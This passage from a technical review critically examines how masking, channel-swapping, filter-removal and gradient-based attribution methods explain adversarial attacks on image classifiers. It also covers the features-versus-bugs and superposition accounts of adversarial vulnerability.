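Their example is $f = (x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 3)$ at the input $(3, 4)$, where the output is 1. Filling absent inputs with 2 and 3 respectively makes the output zero whenever either is missing. Only the pair then has a nonzero contribution, which is 1, so each input has a Shapley value of 1/2. Filling both with 1 instead gives contributions of 2 from the empty group, −4 and −3 from the single inputs, and 6 from the pair. The Shapley values become −1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Only the fill values have changed, but $x_1$ now seems to have lowered the output and $x_2$ seems irrelevant.

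Ren and colleagues conclude that a good fill should remove existing contributions without creating new ones. They measured the total strength of the contributions in masked images relative to the original, after subtracting what random noise produces, with lower values indicating a better fill.

| Fill | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
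| Sampled to fit the visible pixels | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

On MNIST, masking with zero left more structure than the original digit had. The mean value was the best of the simple fills on MNIST and the worst on CIFAR-10, which agrees with Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler's finding that there is no universal choice. (Sampling values to fit the visible pixels is the conditional averaging that can credit pixels the classifier ignores.) The result in the last row is not very surprising, because Ren and colleagues trained the learned fill to suppress contributions from small groups, which nearly amounts to training it to score well. They also used only 20 images from each collection.

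Their fill-value experiment is the only one here that used attacked images. They initialised the learned fill with an adversarial image and checked whether training moved it towards the clean one. On MNIST, the $L_2$ distance to the clean image fell from 2.33 to 0.43 for one network and from 2.53 to 1.15 for another. On CIFAR-10, it fell only from 1.19 to 1.11. The MNIST distances may have fallen because most of a clean digit image is black background, so any training that pushes the background back towards black will reduce the distance. The experiment tests whether a fill resembles the clean image, but doesn't identify the pixels responsible for the error.

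One could also train the classifier on masked images, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, fill masked regions with random noise that has the same mean and spread as the image, and train a classifier on masked and unmasked versions together. But this doesn't help explain a classifier that someone has already attacked, because retraining produces a different classifier.

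### Switching off part of the network

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler's own method, Activation-Deactivation, doesn't fill pixels at all. It runs the network on the original image and sets to zero the internal activations that come from the masked region. It repeats this at several points in the network, because each convolution combines neighbouring positions and would otherwise carry information out of the region. When nothing is masked, the altered network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

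The pixel sets ReX found this way were quite different from those it found by filling, with Dice coefficients of at most 0.47, and their labels survived more often on plain backgrounds. On photographs of other things, the labels survived much less often, only about 20% of the time even for sets that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. A set that is sufficient when the rest of the network is inactive is therefore usually not sufficient when the image also contains another object.

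The method still uses a fill value, zero, but applies it to the activations instead of the pixels. This is probably an improvement in networks with ReLUs, where zeros are common and typically mean that a pattern is absent. A more practical problem is that some information from masked pixels leaks through. At the edge of the region, a convolution mixes masked and visible pixels, and the method has to keep or discard the mixture as a whole. In the experiments, it keeps any activation with at least one visible input. If the masked pixels are scattered over the image, nearly every activation is such a mixture, so the method would be poor at removing a sparse attack that changes isolated pixels. It also works only for convolutional networks so far.

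Another experiment shows why the timing of the removal matters. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, took images with a misleading cue, such as a water background behind a land bird, and made a matching version of each without the cue. They ran the network on both. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run, and computed the share of the cue's effect that this undid:

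$$W_l = \frac{Z_c(x) - Z_c^{(l)}}{Z_c(x) - Z_c(x_{\text{no cue}})}.$$

Here $Z_c^{(l)}$ is the logit after the replacement at layer $l$. The share was high in early layers. In 86% to 93% of cases it later fell and stayed low, typically from about 60% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to other positions, so clearing its original location no longer removed that influence.

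Wang and Lu's subtitle says that classifiers keep using visual cues after they are removed, which happens when the cues are removed only at a late layer. Removing a cue from the input does remove its effect, since Wang and Lu define the effect by comparing the input with and without the cue. Their finding therefore doesn't undermine pixel masking, but a method that switches off a region inside the network has to begin early, as Activation-Deactivation does. Wang and Lu studied backgrounds and accompanying objects, not adversarial perturbations, which have no single location to clear when they cover the whole image.

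### Minimal sets in an attacked image

The linear classifier with 784 pixels shows how strongly the fill could affect the number of attacked pixels needed to preserve the wrong label. Suppose half of the weights are 0.05, half are −0.05, and every clean pixel is mid-grey, at 0.5. Because the weights cancel, the clean image scores 3, as does any image that is entirely black, white or grey. The attack brightens the 392 pixels with negative weights to 0.6 and darkens the others to 0.4, which lowers the score to −0.92 and flips the label.

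| Fill | Most useful pixels to keep | Each lowers the score by | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | Brightened | 0.03 | 101 pixels |
| White (1) | Darkened | 0.03 | 101 pixels |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | Any | 0.005 | 601 pixels |

The smallest sets for black and white have no pixel in common. Each contains 101 pixels, or 13% of the image, and any other 101 of the same 392 pixels would work as well. All 784 pixels contributed equally to the attack, although a set this small looks like a reasonably local explanation.

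This hardly matters for a detector, which only needs a fill that makes it respond differently to clean and attacked images, but it matters a great deal if someone interprets the masked pixels as the cause of the error. The experiments that blacked out high-ranking pixels in attacked images would need repeating with other fills before anyone could say that those pixels, rather than their contrast with black, produced the wrong label.

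Mid-grey is special in this example because it equals the clean image. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow the fill to be another image, so an experimenter who has the clean version can use it as the fill for the attacked one. A minimal sufficient set is then a minimal part of the perturbation that still produces the wrong label. As in the restoring experiments, this leaves no blank patches that could distort the network's prediction. Minimal sets also capture joint effects. When an attack needs both of two changes, the only minimal set contains both, and when either is enough, there are two sets of one pixel each. ReX could run this search with little modification, although its assumption about rectangles is most likely to fail when a perturbation is spread evenly over the image. None of the papers on minimal sets reports such an experiment.

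## Interventions inside the network

A pixel map can locate the part of a perturbation that changes a prediction, but it doesn't show how the network represents that part. Researchers have investigated this by intervening on the patterns that the network computes from the pixels. In an early attempt, Yang, Liu and colleagues measured the effects of internal units, but those effects collapsed under random masking as well as under adversarial attack.

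### Swapping channels between clean and attacked images

A convolutional layer uses a small filter, called a kernel, to compute each of its pattern grids, or channels. In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) tested which channels carry an attack into the rest of the network.

They run the network up to a chosen layer on the clean image and on the adversarial one, which gives channels $h_i$ and $h'_i$. They then replace a set $\Phi$ of the clean channels with their attacked versions,

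$$h^\Phi_i = \begin{cases} h'_i & \text{if } i \in \Phi \\ h_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and run the remaining layers on the mixture. They record the average size of the change in the logits and the loss of accuracy, using only images that the network had classified correctly. This is like adding part of a perturbation to a clean image, except that the parts are patterns instead of regions.

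The table shows the most damaging swaps in the first convolutional layer, using a strong version of projected gradient descent. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Images | Channels in the layer | Channels swapped | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 16 | 7 | over 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 3 | 98% |
| Imagenette | 32 | 4 | over 50% |

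Most of the 560 possible sets of three channels out of 16 did little harm on CIFAR-10. An attack that covers the whole image can therefore depend on very few of the patterns the first layer detects.

Coppola and Lee had to swap nearly all 16 channels to do comparable damage with two other attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and one that uses only the network's outputs. They infer that these attacks work through a different mechanism, but the attacks may just be weaker. Suppose the correct label's logit leads by 3 on the clean image. If an attack lowers the lead by 12, swapping channels that carry a quarter of its effect is enough to change the label. If it lowers the lead by only 3.1, the swapped channels have to carry 97% of the effect. Consistent with this explanation, sets of channels that had large effects on the logits under one attack also had large effects under the others.

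The swaps show that a few attacked channels are sufficient for failure, but not that they are necessary for it. Testing that would require putting three clean channels into the attacked representation, and the other 13 might still produce the wrong label.

Channels with larger kernel weights tended to be more vulnerable, which Coppola and Lee attribute to large weights amplifying the perturbation. That can't fully explain the result in the two larger networks if, as is standard in these designs, batch normalisation follows the first convolution. This step divides each channel by its typical spread, so doubling a kernel's weights would make no difference to later layers. A channel's vulnerability would then depend on how strongly its kernel responds to the perturbation compared with ordinary images.

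### Differences between layers

Coppola and Lee tested only the first layer, so their results don't show how the concentration changes with depth. Other researchers have compared layers, but without swapping anything.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's output, relative to the typical distance between the outputs for two different images. In VGG16 and AlexNet, the first few layers were almost as robust by this measure as those of an adversarially trained ResNet, but the later layers were not.

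In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. They counted the patterns active in a ResNet-18 for 100,000 images of each kind.

| Part of the network | Clean | Single-step gradient sign | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
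| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The excess over clean images grows from 12% at the first convolution to 179% at the last stage under projected gradient descent, but shrinks from 28% to 2% under the single-step attack. An iterative attack may begin by altering a few channels and end up activating hundreds of patterns. But an autoencoder that learned its dictionary from ordinary images may also use more patterns to describe unfamiliar activations, whether or not those patterns affect the label.

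### Removing filters one at a time

The detector *CausAdv* intervenes in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. It removes one filter at a time and computes the drop in the predicted class's probability, $P - P'$. A filter counts as causal if this effect is positive. The method then compares the image's list of effects with the lists for prototypes, the images that the network classifies most confidently in each class.

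In the main ImageNet test, an image passes if its predicted class is among the five whose prototypes' lists correlate most strongly with the image's list. The table gives the share of 6,000 images that failed. In cells with two values, the first is for the targeted version of the attack and the second is for the untargeted version.

| Images | Attack succeeded | Image flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 30% |
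| Single-step gradient sign | 91%, 94% | 91%, 82% |
| Projected gradient descent | 93%, 90% | 86%, 83% |
| Basic iterative method | 93%, 96% | 100%, 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 33%, 36% | 66%, 68% |
| Square attack (untargeted only) | 58% | 66% |

The detection rates of 34% and 32% that *CausAdv* reports for Carlini and Wagner's attack are actually the shares of attacked images that passed its test. The test therefore detected 66% and 68% of them, but it also flagged 30% of clean images, which would mean far too many false alarms in practice. A stricter test, which requires an image's strongest filters to be among the prototype's strongest, flagged over 70% of clean images in every setting.

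The results on CIFAR-10 raise a more basic problem. The untargeted basic iterative method changed only 1,049 of 10,000 labels, but 8,414 of the attacked images failed the correlation test, compared with 1,014 clean ones. At least 7,365 images therefore failed even though the attack had not changed their label. The filter effects seem to register that someone has altered the image, and they can't tell us why the network made a mistake if they change just as much when it makes none. (The low success rate is itself odd, since Coppola and Lee fooled a CIFAR-10 network on every image with a perturbation limit a third as large.)

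The score on the basic iterative method is perfect because no filter had a measurable effect in these ImageNet images. *CausAdv* interprets this as an absence of causal features, but the cause may be extreme confidence, as it may have been for the effects Yang, Liu and colleagues measured. If the wrong class leads by 20 logits, removing a filter can change its probability by too little to show up in single precision. Projected gradient descent produced the same near-zero effects once the perturbation limit was doubled, which fits this explanation. However, even the most confidently classified clean image of each class had filters with measurable effects, which is evidence against it. Measuring effects on logits would settle this question too.

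The method also produces heat maps by highlighting where the filters that matter for the predicted class's prototype are active in the new image. The maps cover the relevant object on clean images and look meaningless on attacked ones. One would expect a meaningless map when looking for a toaster's features in a photograph of a dog, with or without an attack. Drawing the wrong class's map on the clean image as well would be a useful control. Like Yang, Liu and colleagues' map, these maps show where influential units are active, not which pixels would change the output.

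### Fragile but real patterns

None of these experiments explains why a network responds to patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that it responds to them because they help it classify ordinary images.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

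$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{d}\, y\,f(x+d)\Big] > 0.$$

If the first average is 0.3 and an attacker can always push the feature 0.5 in the wrong direction, the second is −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a network for using such features.

The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from training on images that look mislabelled. Ilyas et al. perturbed a photograph of, say, a dog until a standard network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary photographs. With randomly chosen target classes, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. In a second version, every class had a fixed wrong target, so the visible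 object consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered photographs.

This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the second dataset. The kinds that learned most from it also misclassified the original network's adversarial images most often.

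Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that part of the result with random targets comes from features that people recognise. A perturbation towards "cat" can contain a faint version of these features, and they accounted for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this leakage can't explain the result with fixed targets, because the recognisable features in that version point to the wrong class.

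### Attacks that exploit no such pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks meant to fool only one network. Each step moves the image towards the wrong label for that network and towards the correct label for ten others trained on the same task. The attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on the chosen network but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with these images, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.5%, well below chance.

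A second example has no fragile patterns to exploit. Each image is entirely black or entirely white apart from slight noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. Pixel values run from about −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01.

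Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they never claimed that all adversarial images exploit useful features, only that fixing a network's bugs would not remove the ones that do. The remaining disagreement is about how common those images are.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) try to measure this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They run the clean and adversarial images through four networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. If the four networks' average output hardly changes, they count the attack as a bug in the attacked network. If it changes about as much as it differs between two clean images from the classes involved, they conclude that the attack altered real features. The table uses a cutoff of one tenth of that difference for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

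| Largest change per pixel value | Successful attacks that count as bugs |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Each side is therefore right about different attacks. When each pixel can change by at most 8/255, a common limit in experiments, almost every successful attack alters features that other networks also use. However, the method assumes that separately trained networks learn the same useful patterns from the data but have different bugs.

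The two kinds also differ in stability. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to adversarial images made with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Images from ordinary attacks kept the wrong label 95% of the time, while those from attacks designed not to transfer returned to the correct label 86% of the time. Detectors that rely on adversarial images being unstable may therefore work best on bugs.

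*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions whether fragile features should count as features. Li and colleagues trained networks on images that contained only robust or only fragile features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that learn without labels. They then compared the accuracy with that of networks trained in the same way on natural images. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, robust features gave 79% of the natural accuracy and fragile features gave 31%. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That seems fair, but it doesn't weaken the explanation of adversarial misclassification much, because the classifiers under attack learned from labels and would be expected to use shortcuts that work for labelled training.

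### Features that share dimensions

A newer account looks for the cause in how networks store features. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, superposition means that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features are directions in the space of activations, and too many directions can't all be perpendicular. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, reading out feature $j$ gives

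$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i.$$

The sum is interference from other features. It usually stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target's readout rises by 0.5. This is Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about many small pixel changes, moved from pixels to features. (A single neuron that responds to several features isn't enough to show superposition, because perpendicular directions can also involve the same neurons.)

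Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in small linear networks where they could control the overlap between features. The attacks closely matched the directions predicted from the overlap, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to as much as 98% when the networks' features were arranged more similarly.

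They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they predicted the effect on every other class $c$ from the output weights alone, as $w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between this prediction and the perturbation's estimated effect on the logits was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

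Part of this decline probably comes from the measure itself. The estimated effect on class $c$ is $w_c^\top u$, where $u$ is, to first order, the shift that the perturbation causes in the narrow layer. In two dimensions, a shift that favours $t$ over $s$ cannot differ much from $w_t - w_s$, so the correlation will tend to be high whatever makes the network vulnerable. The shift can differ much more in ten dimensions. Attacks also succeeded in the ten-dimensional networks, where the overlap was small, and Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

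Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made the models more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, and they take this as a sign of less superposition.

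They could think of no other explanation, but one follows from Ilyas and colleagues' account. A network that has learned to ignore fragile features has fewer features to represent, so its activations are easier to reconstruct. Autoencoders also call for caution, because Shi and colleagues report that those whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Testing the claim would require changing the amount of superposition in a full-sized classifier while leaving everything else alone, and nobody has done this yet.

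### What pixel effects could settle

Pixel effects on the output depend only on the function the network computes. Two networks that give the same output for every image have identical pixel effects, even if one represents its features along a few overlapping directions and the other along separate ones. A map of these effects therefore cannot show that features overlap or that an attack works through three channels.

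They could count against a specific version of the superposition account. The formula $w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$ predicts which uninvolved classes should gain or lose from an attack. An experimenter could restore the whole perturbation, or one region at a time, and record all the logits. If the logits did not change as predicted, the overlaps between the output weights would not explain that attack. A match would be weaker evidence, for the reason given above.

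Effects in a single network can't show whether an attack exploits a real pattern or a bug, because that depends partly on the data. Both kinds of attack change the label, and both could produce the same restoring map. Comparing several networks would help. If the perturbation in a region raises the wrong label's logit in separately trained networks, it probably contains a pattern they all learned from the data. If it does so only in the attacked network, it more likely exploits a bug. Crawford and colleagues make this comparison for whole perturbations, and repeating it region by region would show whether a single perturbation exploits both patterns and bugs.

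The ACE of individual pixels is less suited to this test. A pixel's ACE can be zero, as it is for $x_2$ in Goldstein and colleagues' function, even when the classifier relies on a feature that involves the pixel and that an attacker can exploit.

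## Comparisons with gradient-based saliency

Gradient saliency handles Goldstein and colleagues' function well because it uses only the image being explained. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ has the right sign in every case, whereas that sign is lost in the ACE's average. A gradient map also takes very little compute, but its main weakness is that it describes only very small changes.

### The gradient as a limit of individual effects

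The derivative of a logit $Z$ with respect to pixel $i$ at image $u$ is

$$\frac{\partial Z}{\partial x_i}(u) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{Z(u \text{ with } x_i = u_i + h) - Z(u)}{h}.$$

The numerator in the definition of the derivative is the individual effect of brightening the pixel by $h$, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat the gradient as a special case of an individual effect. Where the derivative exists, a gradient and an intervention on the same pixel of the same image can differ only because the intervention changes the pixel by a finite amount.

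The gradient and the ACE can disagree completely where the function is flat. Suppose a logit equals five times a pixel's value up to 0.6 and stays at 3 for brighter values. At 0.9 the gradient is zero, but blacking out the pixel lowers the logit by 3, and the pixel's ACE is $3 - 2.1 = 0.9$. Integrated gradients from a black baseline give 3, because the path crosses the sloping part.

The zero gradient is still accurate for an attacker who can change the pixel by at most 0.1. With a limit of 0.4, the attacker can darken the pixel to 0.5 and lower the logit by 0.5, but the gradient doesn't show this.

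### Where a change would matter and what an attack did

A gradient map of the clean image shows how much a small change to each pixel would matter. It contains no information about any particular perturbation. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$ and $d_i$ the change that an attack made there, then for small changes

$$Z(x') - Z(x) \approx \sum_i g_i d_i.$$

A pixel with a large gradient contributes nothing if the attack did not change it. The sizes of the gradients are proportional to the contributions only when every pixel changes by the same amount, as in a gradient-sign attack.

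Multiplying each gradient by $d_i$ solves this problem, but the gradient itself can change between the clean and the adversarial image. Integrated gradients account for this change if the baseline is the clean image instead of a black one. The path then runs from the clean image to the adversarial image, and the pixels' attributions add up to the attack's full effect. The table compares the methods for the output $x_1x_2$ and an attack that moves the image from $(0.8, 0.8)$ to $(0.9, 0.9)$, which raises the output by 0.17.

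| Method | Value for each pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image's gradient times the change | 0.080 | 0.16 |
| Restoring the pixel | 0.090 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients from clean to adversarial | 0.085 | 0.17 |
| Change in ACE | 0.050 | 0.10 |

Gradients can therefore explain an attack quite well, provided one combines them with the perturbation. Most published gradient maps don't do this.

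### Gradient maps of attacked images

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, compared saliency maps of clean and attacked photographs for the VGG16 network. They used the single-step gradient-sign attack, its iterative version, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. With every existing saliency method they tried, the map for the predicted class looked the same before and after the attack. They argue that this is a failure because the explanation should reflect the network's changed decision.

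A gradient map may be accurate even if it shows no sign of an attack. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, which is the same for every image, so the map describes the classifier perfectly but can't show whether an image has been attacked.

Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU, produces maps for two different classes that highlight nearly the same pixels but with different strengths. Gu and Tresp's remedy is to divide each colour channel of each map by that channel's total, subtract one class's map from the other's and keep the positive values. For a photograph of a vulture, this map highlighted the bird's head. It highlighted the wings after a successful attack changed the label to "kite", but still highlighted the head after failed attacks.

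Subtracting the maps makes sense because the label depends on the difference between the logits. Dividing each map by its total first is harder to justify. If the "kite" map were exactly three times the "vulture" map at every pixel, the two would cancel after the division, even though those pixels would still affect the logit difference. For plain gradients, subtracting the raw maps gives the exact gradient of that difference.

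They also perturbed the pixels that each method highlighted in adversarial images from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The network's accuracy recovered more with their causal-effect maps than with the other methods' maps. These images lie so close to a decision boundary that changing pixels almost anywhere can restore the correct label, so the comparison between methods is better evidence than the recovery itself.

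### Changing the map but not the label

An attacker can also target the explanation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) cites earlier work in which imperceptible changes to the input drastically altered saliency maps while the top label stayed the same.

A small change to an image can change the gradient sharply while barely changing the output. For example, suppose a function of two pixels outputs the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. At $(0.501, 0.500)$, the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. Darkening the first pixel by 0.002 swaps these values but lowers the output by only 0.001. A ReLU network has many linear regions, and its gradient can jump in the same way at each border between them.

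ACE values don't jump in this example. If the two pixels are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the same change lowers the ACE of $x_1$ by 0.001. The ACE is stable because changes to the other pixels don't affect it, which is also why it misses so much about an attack.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests of saliency-map fragility largely ignore how much the network's outputs changed. If the logits changed a lot, an accurate map should change too, and counting that change against the saliency method would be wrong, because the weakness is in the network. In the two-pixel example the output barely changes, so the instability there comes from the gradient.

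### Randomising the weights

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the network. An edge detector outlines a dog clearly, but it draws the same outline whatever the classifier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check that compares a trained network's map with the map drawn after the network's weights are replaced with random ones. If the two look alike, the method isn't sensitive to what the network learned. Plain gradients passed this check, but guided backpropagation failed.

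Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute this verdict on causal grounds. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter tests. In MNIST, the digit is the only object in the picture. A trained network and a random one may therefore both respond to the digit, and two similar maps may both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder and propose averaging over tasks $t$:

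$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\, P(t \mid x),$$

where $S$ is the map, $M_t$ the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ the random network.

Yona and Greenfeld are right that the effect of training on the map depends on the task, but strictly speaking, this isn't confounding. The check compares two networks on the same image, and holding the image fixed blocks the path from the task through the image to the map.

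They tested this on tasks where the correct map was known. In one, they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and its guided map of an intact digit differed clearly from the random network's. In another, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a shape. One network learned to classify the digit and another the shape, each with 99% accuracy, and both gradient methods highlighted the relevant object. Both methods also highlighted the espresso in a picture that paired it with a baboon, when only the espresso determined the label.

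Both methods pass the check on these tasks, so it can't be used to choose between them. Maps made by intervening on pixels should also pass, because each value is a difference between outputs of the network being tested. The check is a weak test because passing shows only that a map depends on the network.

### Tests against a known answer

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' sequence experiment is a stricter test. They designed the data so that the first three entries determine the class, but their network, which had one hidden unit, reached 98.94% accuracy without using the third. The third entry's ACE of zero was therefore correct, but an evaluator relying on the data's design would have marked it wrong.

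The experiment doesn't settle the order of the other two entries. Replacing the first with noise changed far more predictions than replacing the second, in agreement with integrated gradients. But the average test error rose from 0.01059 to 0.01068 with noise in the first entry and to 0.01072 with noise in the second, which agrees with the ACE. (Noise in the second entry changed only nine labels in a million, which can't raise an error rate by 130 in a million, so this error is presumably a loss computed from probabilities.)

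Their flight example has no such direct check. They trained a recurrent network on NASA flight data to predict a plane's trajectory and examined a landing on a slippery runway, where the pilot couldn't brake in time. The ACE map showed that lateral and longitudinal acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier had strong effects on the lateral acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. A normal flight's map had no clear structure. The integrated gradients maps differed little between the two flights.

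Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that the ACE map agrees with the flight recorder's report, but that report describes what happened to the plane, not which inputs the network used. An ACE map also tends to highlight inputs with unusual values, because it compares each value with the average over the input's range. The example shows that the ACE can separate an abnormal flight from a normal one, but it's weak evidence that the map describes the network accurately.

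Planting a feature gives the experimenter more control. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) randomly labeled reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in those labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network could learn the labels only from the articles, and it reached over 97% accuracy. Yet the articles received 8.6% of its attention weights, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

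*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2026) tests both gradient and masking methods on images. Penzel and Denzler trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using either ordinary photographs or sets in which fur colour indicated the correct label. They also trained skin-lesion classifiers on data in which half of the healthy moles had a colourful patch beside them. They then edited the fur colour or added a patch, and tested whether the change in a method's map could predict whether the network's output would change. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP mask parts of the image. The last column is Penzel and Denzler's own score, and all values are percentages of correct predictions.

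| Network | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | LIME | SHAP | Property score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fur colours | 84.7 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
| Only dark cats and light dogs | 61.4 | 64.8 | 67.7 | 58.6 | 60.9 | 84.3 |
| Only light cats and dark dogs | 64.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 82.2 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet18 | 80.0 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 95.5 |
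| Skin lesions, vision transformer | 80.3 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 95.1 |

Neither family of maps is consistently better. Among the maps, occlusion does best on the networks with a fur bias, but LIME and SHAP do worst there, and Grad-CAM does best on skin lesions. Always predicting no change would probably give the nearly identical values in the top row. The property score has a built-in advantage because it is computed from the network's outputs during the same edit whose result it has to predict.

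### Graded interventions

The property score combines gradients with interventions. Penzel and Denzler use an image-editing model to change one property in small steps, for instance from light fur to dark. They run the classifier on each version, estimate the slope of its output at each step from neighbouring versions, and average the absolute slopes:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{X}} \left|\frac{dF(I_s)}{ds}\right|,$$

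where $I_s$ is the image at step $s$, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of steps, and $F$ the output.

Comparing only the first and last versions could miss an effect. In the paper's example, greying a young person's hair might raise an age classifier's prediction until the hair turns white, a colour fashionable among the young, when the prediction would fall again. The rise and fall would cancel in a before-and-after comparison, but the average of absolute slopes counts both. Random fluctuations also raise this average, so the steps are shuffled 10,000 times to see how large a score arises by chance.

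For one photograph of a dog, the scores for fur colour were 0.0109 and 0.0110 in the two biased networks and 0.0099 in the unbiased one, but only the biased networks changed their label. A high score therefore shows that the output responds to the property, but it doesn't show that the network relies on the property to choose the label.

The same idea applies to adversarial images, with the strength of the attack as the graded property. The image at strength $s$ is the clean image plus $s$ times the perturbation, where $s$ increases from 0 to 1. At each step, the slope of a logit with respect to $s$ is the sum of $g_i d_i$ over the pixels, where $g_i$ is the logit's gradient with respect to pixel $i$ and $d_i$ is the full perturbation of that pixel. Averaging each pixel's term over $s$, without taking absolute values, gives exactly the integrated gradients from the clean image to the adversarial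 one.

### What attributions cannot reveal

Better tests might identify a better map, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods cannot answer some questions. A method is *complete* if the values it assigns to an image's pixels sum to the model's output for that image minus the model's average output over a baseline distribution. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one-pixel functions, each pixel's value depends only on that pixel's function. Integrated gradients (under mild conditions) and SHAP have both properties.

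Imagine a user who sees only a pixel's value and wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the pixel gets slightly brighter. The theorem limits any rule the user might adopt:

$$\text{sensitivity} \le 1 - \text{specificity}.$$

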